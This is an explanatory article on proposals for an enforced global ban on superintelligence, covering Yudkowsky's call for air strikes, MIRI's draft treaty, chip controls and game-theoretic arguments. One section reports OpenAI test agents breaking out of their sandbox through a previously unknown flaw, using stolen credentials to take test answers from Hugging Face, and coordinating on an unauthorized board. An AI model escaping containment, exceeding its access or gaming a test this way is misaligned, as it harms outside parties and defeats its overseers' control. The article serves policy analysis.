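# Enforced global bans on building superintelligence

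## What is an enforced global halt on superintelligence?

An enforced global halt on superintelligence is a proposed ban on building artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than humans. The ban would cover every state, including those that never agreed to it. Its backers would impose sanctions on anyone who broke it, and would go as far as sabotage and military strikes if milder measures failed. No such ban exists. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, argued for one in TIME magazine in 2023. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the California nonprofit he co-founded, published a draft agreement that would establish one.

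Supporters argue that superintelligence built with methods like today's will probably escape human control and kill everyone, no matter who builds it, so a country that abstains is no safer if another continues. Critics dispute the danger, the remedy or both.

### What counts as superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (the MIRI draft), define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". By this definition, a program that proves theorems beyond any mathematician does not qualify if people are still better at running a company or reading a rival's motives. Scher and colleagues expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans across all cognitive domains, to come before ASI. Their ban would stop development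 well short of superintelligence, before anyone has an AGI that can do AI research, because such a system might produce ASI within months or a few years.

"Smarter" is too loose for a legal text, so the MIRI draft's operative definition is a system that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. Andrea Miotti, whose nonprofit ControlAI campaigns for a ban, uses a third definition. *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* describes swarms of autonomous systems that could "outcompete humanity" and that "no human can control". An AI that surpassed people at everything but still did as they asked would be ASI under Scher and colleagues' definition but not under Miotti's. An inspector cannot measure any of these properties in a system that does not exist yet, which is one reason the MIRI draft regulates the inputs to AI development.

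During 2026 President Donald Trump began calling AI in general "superintelligence", and some outlets followed him. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, for example, tells readers that "SI" is commonly known as AI. When Trump calls superintelligence "almost completely good", he appears to mean AI as a whole, whereas advocates of a ban mean a narrower kind of AI that is still hypothetical.

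### Four policies that people confuse

People talk about "stopping AI" without distinguishing between a voluntary slowdown, a national moratorium, a treaty among willing states, and a ban that some states impose on all the others.

In a voluntary slowdown, developers choose to go slower and remain free to change their minds. In September 2026, the heads of three leading American AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, called for "pacing" AI development. Miotti objects that approaching superintelligence more slowly does nothing about the threat it would pose once built. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos early in 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same. Hunt reports this offer in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* and sees no sign that the companies can or will act on it by themselves.

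A national moratorium is a law that applies only within one country. The British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill for one on 8 September 2026. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers support the bill and that the government considers it the wrong approach. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have also announced a bill. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, links both efforts to fears of powerful systems escaping human control. Sobel's bill would also require the British government to champion an international ban, and Sanders and Casar say they will work towards one.

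A treaty among willing states binds the states that sign it. Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, wants an agreed moratorium of this kind, to last until the public supports the work and scientists broadly accept that it can proceed safely. Signatories might inspect and penalize one another, but a state that stayed out would have no obligations under the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan, for example, never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and are not bound by its prohibitions.

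An enforced global halt applies even to states that have not agreed to it. If a state refuses to sign and then starts a very large training run, the signatories apply sanctions and, if those fail, disable the facility, whereas under an ordinary treaty they can complain or offer inducements. MIRI's draft is written as a treaty, but it counts as an enforced halt because it would let members use force against outsiders as a last resort. ControlAI's position is harder to classify. Miotti wants the United States and its allies to "prevent and deter" the development of superintelligence anywhere in the world, beginning with bilateral agreements, and deterrence implies some sort of threat. The arguments about war, legality and tyranny concern the enforced halt far more than the other three policies.

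### How companies build frontier AI

"Frontier" AI means the most capable current models. Such a model is a very large set of numbers called weights, which Scher and colleagues put at hundreds of billions to trillions. The weights are set by training, in which software feeds the model text or other data, scores its output, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Because engineers do not write the model's behavior line by line, nobody can say with certainty why it made a particular choice or edit its weights by hand to give it a chosen goal, even though it often works very well. Much of the worry about superintelligence stems from these limits. Running the trained model to answer questions or do work is called inference.

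The usual measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations its chips perform, called floating-point operations, or FLOP. (FLOP sometimes means operations per second, which is a speed.) Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both of which were somewhat behind the frontier. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the first model above 10^25, and MIRI's *Summary* of its draft counts about 30 such models by 2025. The largest run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, trained xAI's Grok 4 and used roughly 5 × 10^26. Developers publish few of these figures, so the true record may well be higher.

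The common yardstick for computation on this scale is Nvidia's H100 chip, which can perform 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. At full speed, a single H100 would take about 16,000 years to do the arithmetic used to train Grok 4, and a hundred thousand of them would take about two months. A real training run would take longer because chips spend much of their time below full speed.

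Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or a hundredfold in just under three years. Researchers also keep finding better algorithms and data, which let developers train a more capable model with the same number of operations. The price of running a model at a fixed level of performance is a rough sign of the pace. Epoch AI estimates that it has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, though cheaper hardware and competition presumably account for some of this. As algorithms improve, a ceiling on training compute that prevents dangerous systems this year may allow them a few years later.

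### Why the chips are the usual point of control

A government that wanted to stop large training runs could in principle restrict the data, the code, the researchers or the hardware. Most detailed proposals focus on the hardware. Anyone can copy software for free and send it across a border in seconds, but a frontier training run needs thousands of specialized chips that very few firms know how to make.

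According to MIRI, Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes three parts of the chip that are hard to make: the logic die, which does the arithmetic; high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the die and supplies it with data; and the advanced packaging that joins the two, which TSMC also does. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90% of the world's supply of this packaging and memory in 2025, by value. Logic is less of a bottleneck, because AI chips are a fairly small share of what the leading factories produce. Even so, inspectors monitoring chip production would have few factories to watch.

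The chips are also expensive. MIRI estimates that sixteen H100s cost very roughly $500,000 in 2025 prices, and frontier developers buy or rent them by the hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, about seventeen times its capacity two years earlier. Google DeepMind was close behind, perhaps level, and the five largest Western developers together were using the equivalent of around six million, according to Epoch AI's central estimates. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. By Epoch AI's count, five firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) hold about 71% of the world's AI computing power.

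Chips in such numbers are hard to hide. OpenAI's computing drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough to power about 1.5 million American homes. One of the largest sites, in New Carlisle, Indiana, serves Anthropic. It has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, uses about 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion. Epoch AI tracks the construction of such sites through satellite images and building permits, without any power to inspect them.

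An inspector who finds a data center cannot tell from that alone whether its chips are training models or running them for customers, since the same chips do both. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development on one side and inference on the other. Small clusters are also hard to find. At New Carlisle's rate of power use, sixteen H100-equivalents would draw about 25 kilowatts, roughly what twenty American homes use, and no satellite would pick that out. Nobody knows how small a cluster could still do something dangerous, and how much a ban can rely on chips depends a good deal on the answer.

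### AI in late 2026

Nobody has publicly shown a superintelligence of the kind that advocates of a ban mean. The leading systems of late 2026 work as agents, using software tools to pursue a goal through many steps, for long stretches without a person directing them. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving." Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports his warning that coming models could automate AI research and improve themselves. By then proposals for a ban had moved from specialist forums into legislatures, partly because AI agents being tested at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July.

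OpenAI (2026) has described how it happened. The company was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had reduced their tendency to refuse such work and left its usual safeguards off. The test environment had no direct internet access, only a channel for installing software packages. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that channel and used it to reach the internet. They then worked out that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and used stolen credentials and more previously unknown flaws to take solutions from its production database. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the episode and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, even though OpenAI had tried to keep them isolated from one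 another. About 700 of those agents later took part in the attack.

OpenAI called this a "warning shot". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside a test environment. That seems right, and it is serious because OpenAI is one of the best-resourced developers in the world. The incident is much weaker evidence for the catastrophe that a ban is meant to prevent. OpenAI had set the models to hack, and one security manager quoted by TechCentral.ie blames some 200 test tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. By OpenAI's account, the agents appear to have been trying to pass the test, and Hugging Face's security team caught and stopped them. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, argues in effect that governments should not wait for a worse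 incident.

### Advocates and critics

Yudkowsky is the best-known advocate of an enforced halt. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its thesis. MIRI's small Technical Governance Team wrote the draft agreement and has done most of the work on how a halt might operate. ControlAI does the lobbying, and Miotti reports that it has shared a draft bill with congressional offices of both parties.

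A much larger and looser group also wants a ban but has not committed itself to force. An open letter of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The letter left open how anyone would enforce the prohibition, so signing it does not imply support for air strikes.

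The critics have less in common. Some reject the premise. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to an earlier article by Miotti, treats the extinction scenario as a science fiction trope and argues that advanced AI is more likely to help against pandemics, asteroids and climate change than to wipe out humanity. Others have commercial or national reasons to keep going. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* lists the heads of Nvidia and Meta among those who want to press ahead at full speed, a position that differs from that of Meta's own chief AI officer.

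Others take the danger seriously but prefer a different remedy. Scher and colleagues list the main alternatives to their plan: licensing AI developers, giving defenders the new capabilities early, pooling the work in one international project, or racing ahead while slowing down opponents. Other critics object mainly to the enforcement. They fear that a strike on another country's data centers could start a war, or that an authority strong enough to police AI everywhere could also abuse its position. Scher and colleagues concede part of this last point, writing that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they judge the risk to be smaller than on the present course. They also accept that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

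## What did the 2023 call for air strikes propose?

Yudkowsky wrote his TIME essay in reply to people who were also worried about AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter in which it asked developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, and the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, and Business Insider reported 1,125 signatories in all. Yudkowsky chose not to sign, and within days he published "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down".

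Yudkowsky's main objection to a six-month pause was that it was too short to be of much use. More than sixty years separated the first proposals for AI from the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe, meaning only that it would not kill literally everyone, could easily take half as long. Engineers normally learn from failures, but he expected the first failure with a superhuman system to leave nobody alive to learn from it. His thirty-year figure is a guess by analogy with a different problem, and the real figure could be much smaller or larger.

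### From a moratorium to an air strike

In about three paragraphs, Yudkowsky proposed an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. If the United States went first, he wrote, China would need to see that the Americans were not seeking an advantage. He said he might allow one exemption, for systems trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet, and stopped before they could talk or plan. He would drop the exemption if it complicated matters at all.

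He also proposed that governments shut down all large clusters of GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI, and cap the computing power that anyone could use for a training run. The cap would fall over the years to offset better algorithms.

The essay does not work out how far the cap would have to fall over time. Suppose that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given capability every year. The cap must then halve every year too. It would be about a thousandth of its first level after ten years and about a billionth after thirty. If it had started at 10^24 FLOP, a single H100 could then reach it in roughly a second. Thirty years of steady halving is an assumption, not a forecast, and a moratorium would presumably slow algorithmic progress too. But unless that progress slows a great deal, hardware controls alone cannot sustain a ban on big training runs for decades,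 which is probably why later proposals also restrict research.

To keep the work from moving abroad, the essay calls for immediate multinational agreements and for tracking every GPU sold. It became famous for saying that if intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting conflict less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

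Yudkowsky didn't give a figure for the cap, name a body to carry out inspections, or list any steps between discovering a cluster and bombing it. MIRI's 2025 draft supplies much of what the essay left out.

### The passage about nuclear war

In the most contested lines, which come next, Yudkowsky asked governments to stop treating AI as a contest between nations and to state openly that "preventing AI extinction scenarios is considered a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". He also wanted them to declare that allied nuclear countries would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" if that was needed to reduce the risk of large training runs.

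Many people who reject the rest of the essay could agree that human extinction would be worse than a full nuclear exchange, which might kill billions of people but not necessarily everyone. Accepting a risk of nuclear war to prevent extinction is a much bigger step, because both dangers are uncertain. A government's choice should depend on how likely each one is and on how much a strike would change the odds. Yudkowsky was close to certain that a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone, so the choice looked easy to him.

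### What Yudkowsky said he meant

Yudkowsky later denied on Twitter that he had proposed nuclear strikes. He wrote that a coalition should be ready to destroy the data center by conventional means, even if the country that owned it threatened to retaliate with nuclear weapons. He said the phrase "risk of nuclear exchange" referred to the risk that the country would carry out that threat. He still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first.

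Yudkowsky also explained why he wanted the threat made in public. In his example, Britain, the United States and China all believe that a large Russian cluster could annihilate them, and they intend to bomb it whatever Russia does. The worst outcome would be for Russia to assume that they will back down. He thought this kind of confusion about intentions had started both world wars. He argued that the allies should speak plainly even if they were wrong about the AI, because their belief alone would lead them to attack.

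He replied to the charge that he was calling for violence by saying that politics rests on force and that decent writers admit it. People who defy a law go to jail, he argued, and an effective treaty may mean sanctions that starve families or a war that kills people. He still distinguished lawful force from private force. He thinks restrictive zoning laws are wrong, for instance, but would not endorse shooting a city councillor who enforces them. He also allowed that some lawful force is bad and that one can make a case for John Brown, the American abolitionist who took up arms against slavery.

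The essay never calls for anyone to launch a nuclear weapon, which supports Yudkowsky's statement that he did not propose nuclear first use. But a hurried reader could easily misread it, because it never uses the word "conventional" or says who would fire first, and it mentions the risk of a nuclear exchange in the same sentence as the claim that AI extinction is worse than one.

His comparison with law is weaker. Criminal law binds a thief whether or not he agrees with it, because a legislature has authority over him. The air strike sentence is about a country outside the agreement, and no legislature has that authority over a state that stays out of a treaty. Yudkowsky conceded that most international agreements bind only their signatories and called his proposal "extraordinary", though he cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor as a precedent. One reader answered that no treaty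 had authorized Israel's attack and that it was unlawful. If a strike on a non-signatory would also be unlawful, Yudkowsky cannot defend it by distinguishing lawful force from violence and has to argue that the danger justifies it anyway.

That seems to be his real position. He wrote that a plan requiring every country to sign voluntarily would not be viable, and that the idea had a chance only if a coalition was ready to act against a holdout. He did not expect governments to adopt the idea, and he expected everyone to die.

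The clarifications also narrowed the conditions for a strike. In the TIME essay, a country outside the agreement could be attacked for building a GPU cluster. On Twitter, Yudkowsky limited this to data centers "that might kill everyone on Earth". He probably saw little difference between the two, but the difference would matter considerably to a government that wanted a large cluster for weather forecasting. The essay doesn't specify whether such a cluster could be attacked.

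### How people reacted

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* was among the harshest press coverage. The headline is a rough but defensible summary of how Yudkowsky ranked the two, but the article also says he wanted the world to threaten to "nuke" countries that kept researching AI, which he had not written. Its better point is that the countries most likely to need restraining were the United States and China, and that it is hard to imagine either accepting an air strike on its own soil without going to war. Futurism described the proposal as a shutdown by any means necessary, while Business Insider led with "shut it all down" and the pause letter. The essay also came up at a White House press briefing.

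The longer arguments took place among effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good and had taken AI risk seriously for years. One of them accused Yudkowsky of nuclear brinkmanship and asked readers to imagine the roles reversed, with Xi Jinping threatening to bomb Silicon Valley unless the United States dismantled OpenAI and banned AI research within six months. The critic put the chance of American compliance below 1%. Washington would suspect a bluff and fear that giving in would invite a second ultimatum. It would probably speed up its research and hide its data centers, so the threat would have raised the risk of nuclear war without reducing the risk from AI.

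The reversal is a good test of intuitions, but it omits that the countries making the threat in Yudkowsky's scheme have already shut down their own large clusters, whereas Xi in the example offers nothing. The critic anticipated part of this objection, noting that the real proposal involves several countries bound by a treaty, but replied that a nuclear-armed holdout would see it much as the United States would see Xi's ultimatum. It is hard to predict whether a holdout would be reassured by everyone else's restraint or see it as an opportunity.

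The same critic argued that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would also be frightened enough to spend billions or trillions on making AI safe, and to cut a holdout off from chips, trade and the internet. The danger would then be lower than it is now, and the case for bombing anyone would be weaker. The critic also objected on moral grounds that outsiders might bomb a small country such as Uganda for building a medical AI, under a treaty it had never signed. And a hostile AI that already existed could fake evidence of a secret cluster to trick the nuclear powers into doing the harm it intended. Still, the critic accepted that the proposal might be reasonable for someone who thought doom nearly certain.

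Several other readers also focused on the probability of catastrophe. One wrote that massively increasing the risk of nuclear war would be worthwhile if catastrophe was more than 99% likely, but that the plan was "absolutely insane" if the probability was below 20%. Another worried about people recommending drastic measures based on an estimate they know is far outside the expert range. That reader granted that advising governments is less dangerous than acting alone, because governments will also hear from other experts.

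Defenders said that Yudkowsky had described how serious treaties work and was only unusually frank about it. They expected diplomacy to come first, then sanctions, with most small countries giving way long before anyone sent aircraft. They were partly right, since the essay treated force as a last resort and never said it should be the first response. But as critics pointed out, countries comply with most treaties because they expect the other parties to retaliate in kind or impose economic penalties if they don't, and hardly any treaty authorizes attacks on countries that never joined. For example, governments that badly feared the spread of nuclear weapons did not sign an agreement to bomb every suspicious reactor.

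The dispute continued after the news coverage ended. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)* (2026), Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI risk, was still correcting misconceptions about the call for air strikes. As the title suggests, he considers catastrophe about as likely as not.

### The 2025 book and the 2026 anniversary post

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. According to a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the book has three parts: an argument that AI is dangerous, a story of how disaster might happen, and a discussion of what to do about it. The book's thesis, as quoted by The Decoder, is the same as the one from 2023.

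The book still proposes air strikes, but in more careful language. The allied powers would first tell a holdout that its data center frightens them and ask it to stop. If it refused, they would destroy the site by cyberattack, sabotage or conventional air strike, even under threat of nuclear retaliation. The book is therefore still willing to run a nuclear risk, though it adds a warning and some milder forms of attack. It also specifies that the air strikes would be "conventional", a word that might have spared Yudkowsky much of the trouble in 2023.

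The controls on computing are stricter and more specific than those in the essay, which referred only to "large" clusters. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that nobody should be allowed to keep more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also outlaw publishing research on more powerful and efficient AI methods. In interviews that month, Soares argued more broadly for an international ban on research toward superintelligence, in Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), and Bateman and Soares (2025), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, discussed how the United States, China and other countries could work together to stop it.

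*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post written a year after the book of the same name, draws on events, whereas the TIME essay relied mainly on theory. Yudkowsky wrote the book with Soares, who posts as So8res. According to the post, AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and soon reached the internet, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and the public did not learn how bad the episode had been until August. The book had meanwhile reached people in power, including Representative Brad Sherman, who held up a copy in Congress in January.

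The day before the anniversary, Soares put the thesis a little more cautiously in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, calling the death of everyone on Earth "the most likely outcome". He added that a weaker view, that a rush to superintelligence carries at least a 10% chance of extinction, has become mainstream among AI researchers. If he is right, the essay's central fear is far more widely shared than it was in 2023, but many who share it put the odds at a level that some of Yudkowsky's critics thought much too low to justify bombing a nuclear power.

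## Why do proponents say a ban must be backed by force?

Yudkowsky thought that a ban would fail if every country had to join it of its own accord, and advocates of an enforced halt generally agree. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone.
2. It doesn't matter who builds it, so one builder anywhere is enough.
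3. Sooner or later some capable state or company will doubt the danger, or will see it and gamble anyway.
4. A ban that binds only the willing therefore fails, because it leaves that builder free.

Scher and colleagues support the claim about extinction by pointing to easier problems that developers have failed to solve. Users can still trick leading models into producing output that developers try to block, and the models sometimes lie or exploit loopholes in their tasks. The researchers expect harder problems to appear only in systems so capable that nobody could recover from a failure. This is a good reason to worry, but it falls well short of showing that everyone would probably die, a claim that Scher and colleagues say they do not fully defend.

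Some proponents say everyone has to stop because developers that continued would catch up. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but let others continue, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Nobody knows how far today's most advanced AI is from superintelligence, so a delay of that length might matter a great deal or hardly at all.

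Critics reject different parts of the argument. Some think superintelligence is too distant or too speculative to justify a ban. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* denies that one builder is enough, because a friendly superintelligence could stop a hostile one. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a government that understood the danger would race only if it expected others to. Other critics accept all four steps but still oppose force, because the failure of a voluntary ban does not show that a coercive one would stop the holdout without causing something nearly as bad.

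### The arithmetic of a single breach

Small risks from many builders worry proponents because they add up over time. Suppose, for illustration, that ten actors can build superintelligence and each has a 0.5% chance of doing so in any given year. Over 20 years, that makes 200 chances for a breach, and the probability of no breach is 0.995^200, or about 37%. If each actor's yearly chance were cut to 0.05%, that probability would rise to about 90%.

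Suppose that nine of the ten join a ban and each cuts its yearly chance of a breach to 0.05%, while the tenth stays out, speeds up, and reaches 5% a year. The probability of 20 years without a breach is then about 33%, slightly lower than with no ban. Even if the nine complied perfectly, it would rise only to 36%.

The example assumes that the ten chances are independent. In reality, the actors would use the same chips and learn from the same discoveries, so breaches would tend to cluster, and 20 years without one would be somewhat more likely than these figures imply. The 63% in the original case is also only the chance of a breach. Someone who thinks the first superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone would multiply the two and put the danger at about 6% over 20 years.

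### Would leaders who share the fear still race?

How likely countries are to hold out depends on what their leaders think they would gain by racing. Game theorists would distinguish two situations, shown in the tables below. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to country A and the second is its value to country B.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does best by racing while the other halts:

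| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **A races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B halts, A gets 12 by racing and 10 by halting. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by halting. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 10. A promise to halt would not change either side's choice, and neither would an inspector who can only report that the other side has halted.

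In an assurance game, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, winning alone is worth much less. The numbers below are theirs, arranged to fit the game they describe:

| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only change is that racing alone is now worth 2 instead of 12, because the "winner" has probably started a war, lost control of its AI, or handed its own government to whoever runs the system. A still races if it expects B to race, but it prefers to halt if it expects B to halt. A should halt if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that B will too, so even quite imperfect verification can be enough. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that any adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves an assurance game (there called a stag hunt), which is the easier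 problem.

So where leaders share the fear, a ban depends mainly on verification. Proponents of force accept much of this. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, states that the treaty's stability "relies on the ability to verify the compliance of all Parties". *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the same site, says that no country would do so if it understood the threat. Even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law, has not used them against its enemies.

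But Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that a reckless government might take the risk if it saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They think those odds are badly wrong, but many AI researchers would find them about right. According to the economist Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion, a survey of thousands of researchers found a median estimate of 5% to 10% for extinction or something similarly bad, depending on the wording of the question. A leader who believed the typical expert would therefore see odds close to those at which Yudkowsky and Soares think a government might gamble.

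The gamble can even be reasonable from a national point of view. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will go ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives a more abstract example, a game in which the unsafe move has the higher payoff in every round. Two players who always choose that move do better in total than two who always play safe, until the accumulated risk of losing everything passes about 13%. The exact threshold depends on the chosen numbers, but the example shows how a government could accept a 10% risk and regard itself as prudent.

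### What force adds

A penalty can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a game in which halting is the better choice. In the first table, a sanction that lowers any racer's payoff by more than 2 is enough, since 12 minus the penalty is then less than 10. If inspectors catch only half the cheats, the penalty has to be more than 4. Katzke and Futerman doubt that this helps much when a state thinks its survival is at stake, because no realistic commitment between states could outweigh that concern. Their doubt is reasonable, since a leader who believes that losing the race means subjugation will put up with heavy sanctions. This is presumably why proponents discuss destroying data centers, which would stop a project whatever its leader believed.

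Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, offer a more detailed model of when states would halt without being forced. It is a preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Two countries each choose to pause or race. A racer that wins has a 15% chance of losing control, with ruinous results for both. Let C be the cost of that catastrophe, measured against a safe win worth 1. A country will pause alongside a pausing rival if

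C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

Here W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and q is the country's chance of losing if both sides make the same choice. The safety level s is 0.85 for a racer, and B is (1 − s) divided by the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

Suppose two rivals are evenly matched, the winner takes everything (W = 1), and uncertainty is low (0.1). The formula then gives a threshold for C of about 1.6. Below it, both rivals race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Above it, both would like to pause together, but each fears being the only one to pause. They call this Trust, and it is the assurance game again. Under a companion formula, each would pause regardless of the other once C reached about 9, which they call Safe Harmony.

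Subversion, the case where one country is well ahead, matters most for enforcement. Suppose the leader would win an even race nine times in ten. It will then pause once C is about 1, even if the other country races. The laggard keeps racing until C is about 3.7, because the leader's pause has given it a chance to overtake. Between those values, better inspections would only confirm that the laggard is still racing, so the leader needs some way to change the laggard's mind or stop its project. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more players would narrow the range of conditions that allow a pause, which makes it more likely that at least one laggard will refuse to stop.

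Force may also matter to governments that sincerely want the ban. A government that has stopped its own program is vulnerable if an outsider continues, so it will be tempted to keep a program in reserve. Other members may see this and doubt its good faith. If the members can credibly stop outsiders, none of them needs a reserve program. An American president who fears superintelligence may also have a successor who doesn't. Thomas Hobbes thought promises in general were unsafe to rely on without a power able to enforce them.

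The assurance table also leaves out the option of stopping a rival. A country that expects superintelligence to kill everyone gains nothing by racing, since it would only be helping to build the thing it fears. Its one useful response is to stop the rival. Katzke and Futerman are generally sceptical about the need for strong enforcement, but they also argue that a superintelligence project could provoke rivals to attack it, so their premises allow for force even without a treaty.

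### Bostrom's vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the general version of this worry. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (somewhat harmful, or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

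Nick Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real nuclear weapons need kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so only states have built them. If they had been easy to make, a few people with destructive motives could have destroyed many cities.

The hypothesis itself is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

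- States cannot monitor people closely enough to reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are involved.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

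Bostrom describes several ways a technology could be a black ball. It might let small groups cause mass destruction, as with the easy bombs. It might give a few powerful actors strong reasons to do something catastrophic, such as strike first in a nuclear crisis. It might give millions of people an incentive to cause small harms that add up, as in a much worse version of global warming. Or it might contain a hidden danger that even careful, well-coordinated inventors miss. He puts a race to superintelligence in the second category, because a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and giving up its lead to someone more reckless.

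Bostrom considers four remedies. He thinks stopping all technological development would be hopeless and itself a disaster, although avoiding particular lines of research can make sense. Changing people's motives would help only a little, since a handful of dangerous people could be enough. That leaves extremely effective preventive policing within states and effective global governance between them. For the easy bombs, the policing might mean that everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, which software monitors around the clock. Bostrom reckons this would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. Global governance would have to be strong enough to hold states to an agreement even when they had powerful reasons to defect or never to sign. One dominant superpower could in principle provide it.

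Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He also declines to say whether the remedies would be worth having overall, since they could entrench a tyranny. People who cite him in favor of a world police force therefore go further than he does.

His categories still help show what a ban on superintelligence would require. As long as a dangerous training run takes a giant data center, the relevant actors are a few states and large companies. The main gap is then in global governance, and enforcement would not require people to wear cameras. If better algorithms eventually let a small group do the same work on ordinary hardware, superintelligence would start to resemble the easy bombs, and a ban would need far more intrusive policing.

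### Is the danger too distant?

In June 2026 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, answered an article in Persuasion, apparently by Miotti, with a comparison to jet engines. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama had shared the article. LeCun seems to have meant that nobody could have made jet airliners safe before jet engines existed, and that engineers later made them very safe by building and testing them.

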